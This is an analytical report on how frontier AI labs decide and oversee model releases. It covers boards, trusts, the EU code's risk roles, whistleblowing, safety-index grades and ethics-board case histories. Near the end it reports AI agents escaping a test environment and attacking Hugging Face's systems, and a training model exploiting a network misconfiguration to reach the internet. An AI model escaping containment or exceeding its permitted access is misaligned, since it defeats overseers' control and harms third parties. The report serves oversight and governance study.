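Anthropic designed the trust to have influence mainly through the board. When the company described the trust in 2023, its five trustees had backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic planned for the trust to elect a majority of the company's directors within four years. Trustees who thought the chief executive was making reckless decisions could therefore appoint directors willing to replace him.

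That could matter a great deal over several years, but it wouldn't help in the week before a launch. The 2023 design allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The protection is therefore strongest when shareholders are divided or care little what the trust does, and weaker when a decision costs nearly all of them a lot of money.

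Since April 2026 the trust has also had a right to regular briefings. It can require an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic must also hire an outside reviewer if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers get a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving the report and have 30 days to comment. Their findings could embarrass Anthropic and give the trustees evidence they couldn't get from management. But a 30-day review would finish too late to affect the imagined launch, unless the trust persuades the executives to wait.

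OpenAI's committee can stop the release of a particular model, while the trust's everyday powers concern information and appointments. But the trustees are more independent of the business, because they have no shares and don't sit on the board they help to choose. OpenAI's committee members were also directors when the committee launched.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and companies without a framework

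Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't name a body that would decide on a launch. An earlier version, from February 2025, gave examples of bodies that would approve the company's response to a model near a threshold, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a cofounder, led the first council, and two senior executives jointly led the second. Both were made up of insiders. The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can't tell from the current framework whether the councils can refuse a launch or only comment on it.

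The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt deployment independently of executives. It recommended an executive risk officer, an independent audit and clear authority to make decisions. Google DeepMind is also part of Alphabet, whose executives could presumably overrule its leaders if they refused to launch a model.

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer approves the release. Alexandr Wang took that role in 2025, and he also leads the group that builds Meta's most advanced models. He has full information and clear power to stop a launch, but he is not independent of the project he is judging. His superior, Mark Zuckerberg, appointed him and controls a majority of shareholder votes, so neither a board majority nor an outside shareholder could force Meta to stop against his wishes.

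If Wang approves a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know whom to blame, whereas a large committee can leave no member feeling responsible. A single named decision-maker is therefore not necessarily worse than a council. The problem with Meta's arrangement is that the rules don't require an independent check to catch that executive's mistakes.

xAI has a framework, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. The imagined model could cross a line at xAI without the rules leading anywhere. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published framework when the institute collected its evidence, so there are no public rules to trace at all. Each may well have managers who review releases, and the Chinese companies must comply with their government's rules on AI services. For someone outside these companies, though,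 there is no written promise to compare with what they do.

As a signatory of the EU code of practice, Mistral must write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, but it doesn't necessarily have to publish it. The institute found only that Mistral hasn't published a framework, so Mistral may still have one.

### The roles in the EU code

The code's safety and security chapter has a fuller list of the jobs a company should assign. METR (2025) based a template for company frameworks on the code. The template's section on risk responsibility has headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture, which match Measures 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3. The code covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly frontier models able to cause large-scale harm.

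Measure 8.1 concerns responsibilities and divides the work into four roles:

- **Ownership.** An executive who runs research or product development manages the risks that this work creates.
- **Challenge.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work, and should not also run the business activities that create the risk.
- **Assurance.** Internal auditors, or outside ones where appropriate, check whether the whole process is adequate and report to those who supervise management.
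- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or another suitably independent body, supervises the process.

The second role, which the code calls "support and monitoring", is meant to give the owner of the risk an informed critic of similar rank. A company that divides the roles this way can presume it has met the measure, though it may also comply in other ways.

OpenAI comes close to the code on oversight, because its committee's power to stop a release now has a legal basis. It is weaker on challenge. The Safety Advisory Group has the right task, but its members depend on the people they advise, and the group can't make an executive wait. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share ownership, and the officer also provides much of the challenge. Kaplan holds that post and also leads the company's science. The code tries to avoid this kind of overlap, but Anthropic's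 policy doesn't forbid it. Anthropic does better on assurance, since it promises an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sensible.

Meta assigns ownership clearly, but its approval rule doesn't give anyone else the job of challenging the decision. Meta also declined to sign the EU's code of practice for the AI Act, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Public readers can't confidently match people or bodies at Google DeepMind to the four roles, although Google has signed the code and may have given regulators more detail.

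Under Measure 8.2, companies should give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A risk officer who can demand such monitoring but has no share of the computing budget would have to ask the research teams to slow their own work.

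Measure 8.3 deals with culture, and the code's examples of a healthy one include leaders who make it clear that staff may challenge decisions, assessors with enough independence and sensible incentives, and channels for reporting problems without retaliation. These are harder to verify than an organisation chart. A company can appoint a chief risk officer quickly, but staff will only bring that officer bad news if they have seen others do so without being punished.

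### Whistleblowing policies

An oversight body can only stop what it knows about. Company leaders brief OpenAI's committee on safety tests, and Anthropic's trust normally receives a Risk Report that executives have already approved. Reports from staff are one of the few ways either body can hear a different account.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. They must also be able to take a complaint about the officer to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk, but the policy doesn't guarantee the trust the same notice. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate and not to use contracts that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in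 public. A March 2026 update to its reporting policy lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

In July Anthropic narrowed access to the information that such reports depend on. It used to share complete Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Now it must share them with at least 200 people, and other staff get a version with some of the most sensitive details removed. Anthropic says that a growing company has to contain secrets better, which is reasonable. There is still a good chance that one of 200 informed readers will notice a mistake, but a specialist outside that group may not see the detail that would have worried them.

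OpenAI's framework also lets staff report breaches and ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. At both companies, though, reporting systems built around the safety framework don't cover decisions that the framework allows, even if an employee thinks they are disastrous. In the imagined case, OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advisory group's advice without breaking a rule, and Anthropic's two executives act within their policy if they judge the risk acceptable and proceed.

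California's law fills part of that gap. It protects employees who work on assessing or managing catastrophic risk when they report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken none of its own rules. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. A quarterly report could reach them after a launch, but the employee could also go directly to the state's attorney general.

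Written policies can also differ from practice. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but noted that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and recommended that it bring its culture into line with the policy. The institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that each adopt and publish a policy. These three Chinese companies therefore have no public rule about who can stop a release and no public channel for raising concerns about one.

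### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare these arrangements. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and its own questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's programme on AI governance, then graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew best.

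The reviewers judged companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Overall | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ | Yes |
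| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

Three of the four indicators in the governance column concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and whether staff seem able to use it. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Risk ownership and independent oversight come under "risk governance", one of four indicators in the safety-framework domain. The governance column therefore doesn't rank who could best stop the imagined launch. Anthropic's B partly reflects its reporting rules and its trust, and doesn't mean that its board has more power over a launch than OpenAI's committee does.

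Small differences between grades deserve little weight because not every reviewer graded every domain, so one strict reviewer could noticeably change a company's grade. Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance and Z.ai an F, although the institute criticised them in almost the same words and Z.ai, unlike Alibaba Cloud, had answered the questionnaire. Both also got a D- for a framework even though neither has published one. The institute attributes the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

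The institute campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI, so it isn't a neutral observer. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, also organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company with excellent internal controls could still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

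These two indicators are among ten in the information-sharing domain, and they don't seem to determine the ranking. Averaging the letter grades from only the other five domains leaves the nine companies in the same order, except that Alibaba Cloud moves just ahead of Z.ai. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is also far too large to come from either indicator.

But disclosure also affects the other domains, and no simple recalculation can remove its effect. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. If DeepSeek had a committee with an absolute veto over releases and told nobody, the reviewers would have little reason to raise its grade. A lab with a well-written policy that its executives ignore might score well, unless journalists or former employees had exposed the problem. The institute also warns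 that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

The reviewers received their grading sheets on 3 June, before Anthropic limited access to its full Risk Reports and before OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, so the grades don't reflect either change.

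## Ethics boards and ethics teams: design and case history

A lab can fully follow its safety framework and still launch something that many people think it shouldn't have. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic harm, so they rarely cover weapons contracts, erotic chatbots or biased hiring software. Companies have often handed such questions to an ethics board or a full-time, in-house ethics team. Several of these groups have publicly clashed with their companies, and the disputes give some idea of how much influence the groups had.

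### Five choices in designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. Much of the analysis also applies to committees and teams of employees, because the paper uses "ethics board" for any group meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation.

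"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the company's directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess particular risks, checking the company's risk management in general, interpreting its ethics principles, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers. Overseeing releases is the most direct way to prevent harm, because the company can still hold the model back. Advice to directors achieves little if the directors care mainly about profit. Helping with risk assessments can backfire, since other teams may check a model less carefully if they think the board has already done it.

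An ethics board's legal form affects its power and its access to information. An external board is a separate organisation, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding. An internal board consists of employees, who can get information more easily but have less protection if they oppose management. Management can also disband the board. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts but not on AI releases. Meta pays for the board several years ahead through a trust, so the company can't easily cut funding after an unwelcome ruling. A company that ignores a binding decision faces, at worst, a claim for breach of contract.

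A bad choice of first members can make a board fail before it starts work. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee appoint the first members and the board choose later ones. They would allow a company to remove a member only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of the positions that member took. None of the external boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work, and people who give a few hours a month can't examine a complicated model closely.

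A board's procedures can determine whether it works. If a vote requires almost all members to be present, the board may never manage to object to anything. If only the company can call an extra meeting, members can't respond to an emergency that the company would rather not discuss. A company that supplies all of a board's information can leave out the worst of it or bury it in a long report. Members can partly make up for this by talking to employees they trust or, if they have the budget, by hiring an outside auditor.

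Binding decisions would give a board the most influence, but Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse them for that reason. An advisory board's influence depends mostly on how much trouble the company would face for ignoring its advice. Members can publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave. They can do this only if they know about a plan, and it helps to know early, because dropping a product before it is announced wastes some engineers' time, while dropping it afterwards also embarrasses the chief executive. The right to see plans before the company commits to them, together with the right to publish, probably matters more to an advisory board than its size or the fame of its members.

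### Google's advisory council and Axon's board

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. Its eight members were to meet four times a year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

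The council failed over its membership. Google named the members before finding out whether its own staff would accept them, a problem that a formation committee might have spotted. The council closed before it could advise on anything, so the episode doesn't show whether Google would have listened to it.

The AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted three years and left a fuller record, though Axon isn't a frontier lab. The board's 11 members met officially twice a year and kept in contact informally between meetings. A research group called the Policing Project gave them staff support and drafted their reports. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so for the time being.

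In June 2022, shortly after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project as they left.

Axon had taken the board's advice on face recognition, but nothing obliged the company to consult the board before announcing a product, including the drones. The members could still resign, and their low pay may have made this easier. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings attended, or $15,000 for attending both. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries, so they would give up much more by resigning in protest.

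Board members can resign together only once, though, and they then lose their say over future decisions. Later in 2022, Axon announced a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity.

### Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

The job of Google's Ethical AI team was to research the harms that AI systems could cause and publish papers about them. Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper in 2020 on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said that the paper ignored too much relevant research and had reached reviewers too late. Gebru set conditions for staying, including an explanation of the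 review, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. In December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents out of its systems. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google kept the team and put its responsible-AI work under a new leader, Marian Croak.

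Google's control over publication was the design feature that mattered most. The team had influence mainly through its research, but managers at the company it studied could stop a paper from appearing under Google employees' names and could fire the employees who wrote it. A rule that let researchers publish after a fixed delay, unless a paper revealed trade secrets, might have prevented the first dispute without giving the team any power over products. The attempt to hold back the paper made it famous, but few researchers would accept losing their jobs in exchange for more readers.

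Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that Microsoft then laid off those who remained. Managers wanted to get OpenAI's newest models into Microsoft products quickly. Members of the team had warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods by copying their styles, and employees told Platformer that Microsoft hadn't adopted their suggested remedies. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

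The team could advise designers but couldn't hold back a product, and it depended on executives who were under pressure to launch one. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and its Aether committee, which advises senior leaders, but it lost a group that helped designers put the rules into practice.

Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems such as bias in its systems. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up the team, moving most of its members to the division building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. The breakup did not follow a public dispute over a particular launch. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before its projects could go ahead. A company can end a team with so little power through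 a reorganisation, without anyone having to overrule the team's advice.

### OpenAI's council and adult content

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, with eight members according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. They came mostly from psychology, psychiatry and research on how people use computers. Their role, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI promised regular meetings but said that it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council is purely advisory.

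Hours after the announcement, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police" and that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. He compared the policy to R-rated films, which have safeguards for younger viewers. This is a reasonable position for a company whose product many adults already use to discuss private matters. But announcing it on the day the council launched left the council's members reacting to a public promise, much as Axon's board had to.

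OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

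The council had a strong case about children. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would misclassify around 12 million of them.

OpenAI postponed the feature in early March, before news of the council's vote came out. Its spokesperson said that other work was a higher priority for more users, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In late March OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely and said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September, still gave no launch date.

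The members got the outcome they wanted, but it's hard to tell how much they contributed to it. Emotional attachment was one of their main objections, and OpenAI cited it when it shelved the feature. Staff and investors had objected too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to train models that would write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios. It also suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, because they saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. The council's advice didn't change the plan in January, when the chief executive disagreed with it. By March, OpenAI also had technical, legal and financial reasons to shelve the feature, and the press had reported the council's vote.

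A right to publish would have made that last step more dependable. Without one, the public learned of the objection from a newspaper report of a private briefing. OpenAI's announcement of the council now names only six members and omits the Stanford and Oxford representatives included at the launch, though the change may have nothing to do with the dispute.

OpenAI also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy and one of the executives who opposed the feature, in early January after she took a leave of absence. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI denies that the dismissal was related to her opposition to adult content, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

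The timing fits either account, since an executive who criticises a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a complaint as a pretext. The date of the complaint, the findings of any investigation and how OpenAI handled similar complaints would help settle the matter, but such records rarely become public unless someone sues. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, her former colleagues may not know that, and some may now be slower to criticise a plan the chief executive has announced.

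### Turner's proposal for a review body at Google

In March 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal to stop Google from agreeing to let the US military use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, without firm limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It included draft contract terms and a plan for a Review Body to advise on such contracts. Reports in 2026 that a Google employee had proposed a new ethics body go back to Turner's first-hand account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

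Turner designed the body to be hard to ignore or abolish quietly, while asking for as little formal power as possible. Google's Chief Scientist would choose its members. Google Cloud, which sells the services, would get two of the seven seats, and members would sit out decisions on their own deals. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days and would privately advise the Chief Scientist and Google's chief executive. If they overrode it, the decision would appear in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and disclose any unfixed breaches the body had found.

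This arrangement addresses the main weakness Schuett and colleagues find in internal boards, which is that management can disband them at will. But it relies heavily on the Chief Scientist, and one who wanted to avoid trouble could fill the five remaining seats with like-minded people. Employees would also learn of an overridden objection up to a year late, after Google had signed the contract.

Turner asked Jeff Dean, by then Chief Scientist, to lead the body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says that they never gave him an assessment, and that members of their teams liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke on 27 April. Turner, who says the deal's wording on autonomous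 weapons and surveillance isn't binding, resigned.

This is Turner's side of the story, and he accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. He also reports that Google withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. That suggests Google already had a review process that could sometimes stop a project. Turner objects that reviewers can't weigh a model's uses if the contract allows any lawful use and Google never learns what those uses are.

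Turner also quotes Hassabis's doubt about boards, that one "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Hassabis prefers to have trustworthy people take part in the decisions. Turner replies that such people face the same pressure, and that they hold shares in the company, have friends among its managers and have no duty to explain the outcome. Turner has the better argument on transparency, because employees can hold a body to account for advice on the record, but they can't check what Hassabis argued for in a private meeting or whether it made any difference.

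Google DeepMind staff have since asked for stronger measures than Turner's plan. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, as part of a campaign to unionise, they demanded an independent ethics oversight body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

### Moving ethics work into product teams

Companies that close an ethics team or lose its leader usually say the work continues elsewhere. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and central office. Meta said the people it moved would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. In August 2026 Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left after less than a year. A person familiar with her role said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement, according to Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year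 after joining*. OpenAI replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team".

Placing ethics staff in product teams can work. Someone who sits with the engineers hears about a feature months before a central team does, and can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Bakalar herself had spent six years at Meta building its ethics programmes into Facebook and Instagram. But an ethicist whose manager has a launch target has more reason to keep quiet than one whose manager does not. Dispersed staff may also miss a problem that appears only when several products share the same model.

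The simplest evidence would be published staff records showing how many people a company moved and how many of them still spent most of their time on ethics a year later. In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. The team Microsoft had just closed had about seven people, so his figures support the claim that most of the work was already going on elsewhere, but they don't establish that anyone took over the team's job of advising designers.

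Decision records would be more convincing. For example, a company could list 20 launches that its embedded ethics staff reviewed in the past year, with the changes they asked for and the manager's answer to each. Outsiders could then see whether the staff ever obtained a change that cost the company money. If the list contained trade secrets, the company could have an auditor check it. Without such evidence, a company that has abolished its ethics work can make the same press statement as one that has spread it across teams.

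The public record also overrepresents disasters, because newspapers have little reason to cover a committee that persuades engineers to change a default setting. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) mentions ethics committees at Adobe and Sony, but neither is a well-known case. According to Schuett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's internal review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure system, yet few outsiders have heard of the committee. OpenAI says members of its well-being council helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) adds that the company worked with them while preparing a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These two OpenAI examples are plausible successes, but the company is the only source for them.

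Quiet failures go unreported too, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for ethics boards from the famous cases. A fairer test would be to list every board that existed in a given year, including obscure ones, and ask each company for the last three times its board changed a decision.

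## How internal safety bodies have acted since 2023

Google's and Axon's ethics boards could do little more than object. Some of the safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger powers on paper, and since 2023 both companies have faced several decisions in which safety conflicted with their other goals. The roughly ten well-known cases, nearly all from these two companies, are not enough to establish a success rate, but each shows what can happen, and sometimes how. The useful details in each are what the danger was, who had the authority to act, who actually decided, and how much of the account outsiders can check.

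### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Few oversight bodies at AI labs have had more formal power, since the board controlled the whole company and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. The directors gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

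Their decision lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many expected to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter too. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

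It isn't clear that the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of those three directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But a law firm that reviewed the dispute for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't weigh the two accounts against each other.

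Outsiders can verify who voted to fire Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, who threatened to leave and who lost a board seat. The board had the authority to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without the employees, and they sided with him. The directors might have done better if they had explained their decision, because their vague accusation gave employees little reason to support them. Any later board that wants to stop a launch will also need employees' support, though stopping one model would threaten their jobs and shares much less than removing Altman did.

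### OpenAI's dissolved safety teams

OpenAI's Superalignment team researched how to control future superhuman systems but had no vote on launches. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power promised for its work. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute this.

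Weeks later, OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, which was to make recommendations on safety decisions across the company's projects. Superalignment had been supposed to invent methods that didn't exist yet. A committee can ask whether a method works, but it can't replace the people developing it. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) is therefore too generous in describing the committee as a new team, led by Altman, with the same task as the old one.

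OpenAI later dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very advanced AI. In February 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Achiam has since left OpenAI. The team had existed since 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It didn't test models or approve releases, so disbanding it probably did little to weaken protection against a dangerous launch.

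The Preparedness team matters more because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relies on its risk assessments. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls it the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Counting Mission Alignment would make it the fourth. But OpenAI says the team still exists. In Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a spokesperson says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro no longer leads the team.

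The two accounts may describe the same change. If three specialist groups now report directly to Jain, a critic can say that OpenAI split up the team even though, as OpenAI can say, everyone is still doing the work. For oversight, it matters most whether anyone still combines the groups' results and argues for them as a whole. Jain may do so, but she also runs the rest of safety.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, left. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* reports that Altman has separately given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply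 chains and data centres.

Executives made all these changes, and no public record suggests that a safety committee had to agree. Putting safety under research, like moving ethics staff into product teams, lets staff influence the work early, but Glaese now has to judge the risks of work she is also responsible for. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". He has inside knowledge, but he has since joined Anthropic, a competitor.

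### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's early policy promised to pause training if a model became more capable than the company could safely manage. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It had also hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, but few had.

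A careful person could accept this argument, but it was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had rivals. By 2026, its models were much closer to the point where the promise might have forced it to stop. A commitment doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can rewrite it shortly before it becomes hard to keep, even for good reasons.

Anthropic could make the change without overruling a safety body. Under its rules for amending the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, the board approves it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust gives its view. This is the easiest of the cases to check because outsiders can compare the old and new texts, though they can't find out what the trustees advised or whether any director voted against the revision.

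### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. No court has tested these claims.

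OpenAI admitted part of the problem in its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the attack, its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Neither the advisory group nor the board's committee could have asked about suspicious behaviour that nobody had noticed. The attack also happened during a test in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, long before any meeting about a release.

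The attack therefore seems to have exposed a lack of information more than a lack of authority. The committee had the legal power to demand stronger protection for tests, but it would have needed someone to tell it that the existing protection was weak. The public record doesn't establish whether staff warned it. If they did, the committee would look much worse.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

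Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results) on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened monitoring and delayed parts of the model's development. Axios suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

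OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI said that Astra may be Critical, and continued some training and tests under stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The halt requirement therefore clearly applied only once OpenAI had declared that it met the conditions. The timing could have an innocent explanation, since evaluations take time and OpenAI did slow down before it was sure. But because the requirement depends on a finding that the model is Critical, whoever makes that finding controls when the requirement takes effect.

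The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site.

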